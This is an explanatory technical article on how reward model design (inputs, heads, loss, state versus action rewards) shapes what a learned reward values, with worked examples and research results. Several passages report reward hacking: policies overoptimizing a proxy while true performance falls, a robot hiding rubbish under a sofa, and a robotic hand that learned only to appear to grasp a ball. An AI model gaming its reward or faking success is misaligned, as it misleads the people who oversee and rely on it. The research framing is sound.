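# How Reward Model Architecture Encodes Assumptions About What a Task Values

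## What a reward model is and how its design restricts what it can value

A reward model is a learned function that scores a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answer. Developers use the score to train another system, the policy, to behave in ways that score well, or to pick the best of several outputs. Early work with deep networks applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard step in turning language models into assistants. A network's architecture includes its inputs, the shape of its output and the parts it shares with other tasks. An architectural assumption is a limit or bias that these choices place on what the score can depend on, before anyone has collected any data.

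Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, so someone has to supply the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner, but answering emails or running a business comes with neither, and the goal exists only in the user's intentions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to write its reward as a function of its sensor readings. A rough hand-written function often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the person wanted.

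Language tasks also lack a defined reward, because there is no formula for helpfulness or for a good summary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) frames text generation as a decision problem in which every other part is defined: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with the token added.

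People can often recognize a good result even if they couldn't specify or produce it themselves. In the robot-control tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried, people also found it easier to choose between two results than to score each one consistently. But a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and no person can judge all of it, so a reward model scores results in the person's place. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour.

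### From one human choice to a score

A person watches two recordings of a cleaning robot. In run A, the robot carries the cups to the sink one at a time. In run B, it shoves them along the table and bangs into a chair on the way. Both runs end with the same clean room, and the person picks A.

The reward model scores each run. Its trunk, which is most of the network, turns the recording into a vector of numbers called the hidden representation. Its head, a small final part, turns that vector into a score. For language tasks, the trunk is usually a pretrained language model, and the head can be very simple. Sun and van der Schaar write one common version as r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is the hidden representation and w is a list of learned weights. If training leaves the trunk fixed, this reward model can learn only how to weight and add the numbers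 the trunk already produces.

Suppose the scores come out as 2 for run A and 1 for run B. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Training then compares this prediction with the choice the person made, using the loss

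loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the natural logarithm, the loss here is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the person had picked B. Each training step changes the network's weights to raise the chosen run's score relative to the other's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) shows that the strength of this push is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice.

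| Score of chosen run | Score of rejected run | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore teaches it almost nothing further. This will matter below.

The formula is also an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because the chance of human error does not fall to zero even when one clip is much better than the other. They also scored each clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object to this scoring in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe a car speeding towards a brick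 wall in a clip that ends just before the crash, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash has not happened yet. Most people would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues instead measure how far each clip departs from the best available decisions, and this predicted real people's choices better in a small driving-style grid world.

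*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that even when people do not follow the formula, minimizing the loss brings the predicted probabilities as close to the true ones as the chosen family of score functions allows. Each pair is weighted by how often the data compare it, so a pair that is never compared has no weight in the fit. No single score can represent some patterns, such as people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

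### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to both of the cleaning robot's scores makes them 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, so the prediction stays at 73% and the loss at 0.31. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so no amount of comparison data can determine it. With language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because people compare responses to the same prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well for any function C of the prompt.

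This is harmless for many purposes, because the ranking of responses to a prompt doesn't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that all rewards related in this way also lead to the same optimal policy in the usual training set-up, where the policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Reward model scores can mislead when they are used for comparisons that the training data never contained. One example is an ensemble, in which a developer combines the scores of several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that taking the lowest or the median score is meaningless if each model has learned its own C(x), the constant added to every score for prompt x. The paper addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

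Tasks of varying length are another case. If the cleaning robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until the room is clean, its best plan is to finish quickly. If 2 is added to every step, the reward becomes +1 and its best plan is never to finish. But the addition raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so every predicted preference stays the same. Knox and colleagues proved that the standard model can fail to identify the right reward for this reason. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem, partly by accident. They removed early endings from all episodes because an ending gives away information about the task, and they rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero.

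A third use is filtering training data, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses across many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six open reward models to select the top 30% of a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then selected again after reducing each score by the model's average score on separate reference responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the offsets held useful information about which prompts had good answers. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences. The pairwise loss doesn't constrain the offsets, so the useful information probably came from elsewhere, most likely from the pretrained trunk and from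 weights that all prompts share.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of the reward remains undetermined in general. Even infinitely many comparisons between complete runs cannot determine the reward for anything the policy cannot reach, or rule out shifts of reward between steps that change the total of every run by the same amount. Comparisons between fragments of all lengths, including an empty one, would in theory determine the reward for every step that can occur, but only with infinite data and people whose errors follow the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if a developer moves the reward model to an environment with very different reachable situations, the learned reward will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

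An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Every learner that generalizes has one. A lookup table could store the correct reward for every room it had data on, but it would have no basis for scoring a new room. Leike and colleagues early on called the inductive bias of the reward model "a crucial aspect of reward modeling" and suggested that success might require non-standard ones. Their example is that most deep networks use activation functions made of straight-line pieces, so the network's output continues in a straight line far from the training data. If more wiping earned a higher score in training runs of two to ten wipes, the predicted reward for ten thousand wipes may be enormous.

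### Hard restrictions and soft tendencies

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model receives only a photograph of the room at the end. Runs A and B produce the same photograph, so they get the same score, whatever the network's weights are. The predicted preference is 50% and the loss for the pair stays at 0.69. Each training step pushes the score of A's photograph up and the score of B's down, and the two pushes cancel because the photographs are identical. This is a hard restriction because a network that never receives the robot's movements cannot value them, however many labels it is trained on.

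A model that receives only the motor commands has the opposite limitation. It can distinguish a gentle carry from a shove, but if the commands are the same, it gives the same score whether or not the cup slips from the gripper. A model that receives both inputs can take either difference into account.

Hard restrictions are common. Christiano and colleagues' reward model for simulated robots took the current observation and the action, while their model for Atari took the last four observations and no action. Skalse and colleagues explain that a designer who leaves out an input assumes the true reward does not depend on it. When that assumption is true, it helps, because it can only shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. For example, if only the final room matters, a model that receives only the final room cannot learn a coincidental pattern in the movements.

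A reward model may not learn how to value an input it receives. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalize large torques (turning forces in the joints), but a person watching a short clip cannot see torque. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty. A network that received the actions as input could have represented such a penalty, but the human comparisons would have contained little direct evidence for it.

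Soft tendencies are harder to spot. A network with a soft tendency can represent many patterns but reaches some of them before others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with curve fitting. Limiting a polynomial to low powers of x is a hard restriction, since the polynomial then cannot fit a complicated curve. A polynomial with many powers and a penalty that grows with each power can fit nearly any curve, but it will stay straight unless the data require a bend. Wilson thinks soft tendencies are generally better. In one line of work he cites, networks with a soft tendency toward symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data were only roughly symmetric.

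That evidence comes from outside reward modelling, and a pull towards simple solutions helps only if the simple solution is the right one. In the earlier example of a robot whose reward model receives both the room and the movements, the careful robot might also have been the slow one in the training runs. The network may well then learn speed first, because computing it from the motor commands is easier than recognizing the cups and stains that show whether a table is clean. Once speed alone gives 95% confidence in the right choices, the push from each pair has shrunk to 0.05, and little pressure remains to learn about the table. Something similar happens with language. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on a public preference dataset learned to exploit surface cues. Those cues did predict the chosen response in that dataset, so the problem doesn't show up in the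 loss on that data.

A reviewer can find a hard restriction by reading the list of inputs. Finding a soft tendency takes experiments.

### Three criteria for judging a design

Generalization is how well the reward model scores behaviour that its training data did not contain. This is difficult under distribution shift, when the data the model must score differs from the data it learned from. This shift happens constantly, because the policy changes as it trains and starts producing behaviour that nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate even on situations the policy has never visited, so that the reward can steer the policy towards good situations and away from bad ones.

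Resistance to overoptimization is a reward model's ability to remain a useful guide when a policy is trained hard to maximize its score. The learned reward is a proxy for the true goal, so researchers test it against a gold reward, a better measure that stands in for that goal. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy against it. The predicted reward climbed while the real game score plummeted. In Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

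Interpretability is the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand, a definition Leike and colleagues take from earlier work. For a reward model, it means a reviewer can tell what raised or lowered a score. Leike and colleagues expect this to be easier for a reward model than for a policy if judging a result is easier than producing it.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. The reward model that receives only the final photograph is easy to interpret in one respect, because a reviewer knows without testing it that the movements don't affect the score. It also gives the same score to any new way of moving that leaves the room in the same state. But it doesn't reward a policy for avoiding the chair.

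## How to test whether a design assumption helps

Suppose a designer thinks the cleaning robot's reward should be the sum of a score for the final room and a score for the movements. The reward model would have two heads and add their outputs. One head takes a representation of the photograph as input, and the other takes a representation of the movements. This model can't capture some preferences. If people care about speed only when the room ends up clean, they will prefer a fast run to a slow one in clean rooms and have no preference in dirty rooms, but a sum predicts the same preference in both cases. The benefits are that the model has fewer patterns to choose between and a reviewer can supposedly see how much each part contributed.

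To test whether this trade-off helps, the designer needs a second reward model that is identical to the first except that a single head reads both representations.

### A matched comparison

Both models need the same trunk and the same preference pairs, preferably in the same order. Pairing a new design with a newer trunk would confound the comparison, because the trunk alone can change which responses a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher.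 In their runs, reducing this difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

A fair test starts both designs from the same checkpoint, not just the same model family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models, varying the trunk, the data and the training settings. Trunks that shared a pretrained Llama model but differed in later training produced reward models with different abilities.

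The heads should also be about the same size. Suppose each representation has 512 numbers. A single head with 256 hidden units that reads all 1,024 numbers has 262,400 weights, leaving out constant terms. Two separate heads of the same width have about the same total, 262,656. But a plain linear head has only 1,024 weights. If the two-headed design beat that baseline, the cause could be the roughly 260,000 extra weights rather than the separation. When a designer can't match the sizes, readers at least need to know both.

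The baseline should get as much tuning as the new design. For example, developers usually train reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the eighteen best models that Malik and colleagues list were trained for two. A baseline trained for one pass might lose for that reason alone. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set a good example in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They chose the learning rate in pilot runs, using the loss on prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the final test. They specify the head exactly, as a linear layer on the last token with no constant term. When they tested the effect of noisy labels, they kept the same starting weights, order of comparisons and evaluation responses.

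Finally, each design needs several training runs with different random seeds, because accuracy varies from seed to seed. For each task and network size, *Helping or Herding?* compared 25 reward models that differed only in their seeds. On a summarization task, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If two designs are equally good and each gets one run, the difference between them will have a standard deviation of about 1 point (0.7 × √2), so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one design is better. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages would fall to about 0.4 points.

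Individual scores vary more than accuracy does. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and trunk, and the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of over 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses have equal scores, raising one score by 2 increases the probability that its response is preferred from 50% to 88%. Constant offsets between the models did not explain all of the variance. An error bar computed over test prompts misses this variation because it treats the trained model as fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on language-model training, found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

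### Accuracy on held-out and shifted preferences

The easiest measurement is accuracy, the share of comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. Testing on held-out pairs from the training dataset is necessary, but it can't distinguish models that differ only on new kinds of behaviour. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* had nearly equal held-out accuracy, but when choosing from 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue.

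A designer should therefore also test on shifted preferences, chosen to challenge the assumption. For the two-headed robot model, one test set could combine new rooms with familiar movements, where adding the two scores should help. Another could contain fast and slow runs that leave the room dirty, where adding them should hurt. If the design does equally well on both, either people don't have the preference that the sum rules out or the test is too weak to detect it.

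Public benchmarks offer a broader shift. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and how well it picked the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

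Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Results were significantly worse when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy had, or had been trained on different prompts. This happened even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. So a test that uses reinforcement learning also has to hold the match between reward model and policy constant.

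### Optimizing against a gold reward

The second measurement is to optimize a policy against the reward model and track the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the usual set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

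They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To put both on one axis they used KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. The usual formula for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n = 16. To derive it, replace each response with its rank u, a number between 0 and 1. A single random response has a rank spread evenly over that range, with density 1. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities, or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n, that average is −1/n.

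The derivation assumes that the same response almost never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula therefore works well for long answers but overestimates the divergence for yes-or-no questions.

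Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a is the initial rate of improvement and b measures how quickly overoptimization eats into it. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. This corresponds to 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. Beyond that, the gold reward falls. The last column of the table shows a design with half the b.

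| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, b = 0.2 | Gold reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The second design is far more robust, with a peak twice as high, but at n = 16 it leads by only 0.18, so a designer who tests only small n could easily miss the difference. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the result at n = 60,000. In their experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which is another reason to compare designs at the same proxy size.

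For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(a − b·ln d), with its own values of a and b. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a designer should not compare the methods at equal KL. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look more alike.

Best-of-n makes matched comparisons easier because all the responses come from the starting policy, so one pool can serve every design and seed. Reusing the pool saves a lot of compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up with open models to study ensembles. They needed around 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough for about 8.4 nats. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

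### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but could not find a simple rule for how a and b change. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so a test of two designs on so little data would probably show nothing.

Aouad and colleagues returned to this question in 2026. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. Their proxies come from a different model family and have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the test, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

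Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can at most identify the best of those. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the largest of m draws lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. The KL budget sets a similar limit, and the smaller of the two applies. A developer should therefore let the budget grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

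For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm, 80.3% for a square root and 57.1% for a straight line. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fit this proxy slightly better than the square-root-logarithmic curve, explaining 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square-root-logarithmic curve fit best by a statistically significant margin.

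The two curves fit almost equally well because they have nearly the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) differs from a straight line in ln M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for one slow curve over the other. Aouad and colleagues also did not train policies or use human labels. They reweighted the sampled responses as a stand-in for reinforcement learning.

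Because results improve slowly as comparisons are added, a designer can usefully report the gain from a structural change as the number of extra comparisons needed to match it. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons produces about a third of the total rise. A structural change that achieved the same gain at 30,000 comparisons would be equivalent to adding 270,000 more.

### Why accuracy can mislead

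Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers, X, Y and Z, listed from worst to best. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks them correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, which wrongly ranks Y above Z. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its score minus the average score. These differences are −0.01, 0 and 0.01 under A, so the policy hardly changes, but they are −1, 1 and 0 under B, so the policy quickly stops giving X.

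*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. The variance under B is 10,000 times that under A, so this minimum time is about 22 times longer for A.

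Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this toy case, so a fair comparison first puts the reward models on a common scale. Even then, variance can be low if the large score gaps are between responses that the policy rarely gives. Architecture can also lower the variance. If the head ends in a function that levels off at high values, the gaps between good responses shrink, even though the rankings and accuracy stay the same.

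In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models whose scores were on a common scale. Some of the reward models had learned from the policy's own responses and others from an existing dataset. The researchers made another by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing how it ranked the responses.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
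|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage did not last with longer training, because the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall. After one pass, the correlation with the improvement in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately flattened model, and Razin and colleagues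 say it would not hold for every set of reward models.

The table also shows why the source of the test pairs matters. A reviewer who tested the models only on the dataset's responses would choose the second model over the first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the second guided training poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

Reward variance doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method. A designer who plans to use reinforcement learning should report reward variance for the specific policy being trained, since the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

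Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that some mistakes speed up training. If a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one, a policy can get stuck on it for a long time, and wrongly giving the mediocre response a low score prevents this. They built versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. Accuracy can also be a weak predictor for reward models that write out their judgements. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between these models' accuracy on one benchmark and results after training.

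### What a gold model cannot reveal

Suppose the gold model for the cleaning robot also receives only the final photograph. The policy learns to push rubbish under the sofa, and both the proxy and the gold reward rise. This test detects overoptimization only where the two models disagree, so it misses any error they share.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up cannot detect a mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. As an example of such a mismatch, they mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with each other in ways that make the synthetic test unrealistic.

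*Helping or Herding?* measured such a correlation. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, others with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen responses higher than models with different pretraining seeds did. The judge in those experiments, a larger reward model, was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so the researchers added a second judge, a prompted language model that was not trained on that data.

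The gold model also has an architecture of its own, so the test generally favours designs whose assumptions match the gold model's. For example, a gold model that gives each response a single score cannot produce circular preferences. If its labels are the only data, a design that can represent such cycles cannot show a benefit, even if real people have circular preferences. A designer can reduce this bias by choosing a gold model that has a different trunk and different training data, and that lacks the restriction under test. People should still judge a sample of the final policy's outputs, including some from well past the point where the proxy's score looks best.

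### Checking an interpretability claim

A design meant to be easier to understand also needs a test of whether it is. The two-headed robot model gives separate scores for the room and the movements, but each score is meaningful only as a difference between runs. Adding 5 to every room score and subtracting 5 from every movement score leaves all the totals unchanged, so a run with contributions of 3 and −1 could just as well have −2 and 4.

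A good general check is to plant a known preference and see whether the explanation recovers it. Christian and colleagues did this for a measure of how one language model's values differ from another's. The obvious measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give a word, amounts to an implicit reward, but it can be large for words that neither model would ever produce. It is ln 3, or 1.1, for a word whose probability rises from 10% to 30%, but 6.9 for a junk word that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. They therefore considered several alternatives, including one that multiplies the log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. When they fine-tuned a model to favour ten words associated with authority, this weighted measure was the best at finding them.

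The designer of the cleaning robot could apply the same idea by relabeling some comparisons so that runs passing close to the window always win, then retraining both models and looking at the scores. In the two-headed model, the planted preference should appear in the movement score but not in the room score. The designer should also look for the preference in the single-headed baseline, using a standard explanation method. If a reviewer can find it there just as easily, the separate heads have not made the reward model easier to interpret.

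## Choosing whether reward depends on states, actions or history

The state is the situation at one moment, which for the cleaning robot includes the positions of the robot, the cups and the stains. The action is what the robot does in that situation, and the next state is the situation that follows. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action, such as how far a motor command moves the arm and where the walls stop it. A designer has to decide whether the reward model receives the state, the action, the next state or some combination of them.

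| Input | What the reward can depend on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State (s) | How clean the room is, whether a cup is broken | How hard the motors worked |
| State and action (s, a) | Motor effort | Whether this particular wipe removed the stain, if that is partly luck |
| State, action and next state (s, a, s') | Whether the chair moved during this step | Whether the robot rinsed its cloth ten minutes ago |
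| History | The order of events and how often they happened | Anything that the recording does not show |

The table depends on what the designer includes in the state. A state-only reward cannot penalize effort directly, but it can do so indirectly if the state includes the battery level, because effort drains the battery.

Each extra input also raises the risk that the model will learn a coincidental pattern. A model that receives actions may learn that turning left is good because the sink was on the left in every training run, and it will then give wrong scores in a room where the sink is on the right.

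This choice matters less for a language model that only writes text, because its state already contains the whole history and its dynamics never change. The evidence below therefore comes from robotics and control.

### How a reward can be right in only one environment

Much of this evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations instead of from comparisons. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if a designer adds this term to the reward for every step:

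γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count less. Over a whole run, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. Researchers call this reward shaping.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example in which a shaped reward fails. The example can be pictured as a robot moving between a hall, S, and two rooms, A and B. From the hall, action a takes the robot to room A and action b takes it to room B. From either room, it can only return to the hall. The true reward is 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 in the hall, so the best plan is to keep visiting room A.

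Let Φ be 1 for room A, −1 for room B and 0 for the hall, with γ = 1. The shaped reward is 1 for taking action a in the hall, −1 for taking action b, and 0 for leaving either room. This reward depends on the action, but each round trip has the same total reward as before. Fu and colleagues then swap the effects of the two actions, so that a leads to room B.

| Round trip | True reward | Action-dependent reward |
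|---|---|---|
| Original building, through A (action a) | 1 | 1 |
| Original building, through B (action b) | −1 | −1 |
| After the swap, through A (action b) | 1 | −1 |
| After the swap, through B (action a) | −1 | 1 |

After the swap, a policy trained on the action-dependent reward visits room B forever. More demonstrations in the original building would not have prevented this, because both rewards produce the same behaviour there.

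### A network that separates reward from dynamics

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to keep shaping out of the learned reward. It alternates between two steps. First, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Then the policy trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

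D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function with a fixed structure:

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Both g and h are learned. Once the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs D = ½ everywhere. This requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a in state s.

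The standard model here is an expert that usually picks good actions but chooses with some randomness. For such an expert, this logarithm equals the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the state's value V(s), the total that the expert can expect from that state onwards. If the true reward r depends only on the state and each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as f. So g can represent the true reward, and h can represent V.

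The function h allows g to depend only on the state. To match the expert, f has to differ between actions, which g(s) alone cannot provide. h provides this difference because it is evaluated at the next state, which depends on the action. If g also received the action, it could learn the whole advantage, including which actions worked in the training environment. After training, the designer discards h and trains new policies on g.

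### When a state-only reward is guaranteed to transfer

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. They state two theorems for tasks whose true reward depends only on the state:

- If the learned reward is also state-only and explains the expert's behaviour in one environment, it is disentangled for all dynamics, provided that the training environment meets a condition described below.
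- A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The two-room building fails this condition. Rooms A and B are linked through the hall, but they lead only to the hall, so the hall isn't linked to either room. Even a state-only reward can therefore be wrong. Suppose the learned reward is 2 in the hall, −1 in room A and −3 in room B. Round trips still total 1 through A and −1 through B, so this reward fits the demonstrations. But in a new building where the robot can stay put, the best plan under this reward is to wait in the hall, while the best plan under the true reward is to wait in room A. If the robot had been able to wait in the hall during training, all three states would have been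 linked and the expert's behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

The condition is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot moves to a random state, with the same probabilities whichever action it takes. All the states are linked, but the expert's choices have no effect, so we can't infer anything about the reward from them. The proof of the first theorem works when each action has a definite outcome, and Fu and colleagues explicitly assume this when they prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

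The assumption about the true reward matters most in practice. If people care about effort, the correct reward depends on the action, and a state-only model that receives no measure of effort cannot capture that dependence.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested state-only and state-action versions of AIRL by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. The smallest test used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting from one state. The state-only version recovered this reward, which led to the best possible policy after the dynamics changed. The state-action version learned a shaped reward, and its policy was only slightly better than random after the change.

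In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The opening was to the left of a wall during training and to the right afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The state-action reward encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

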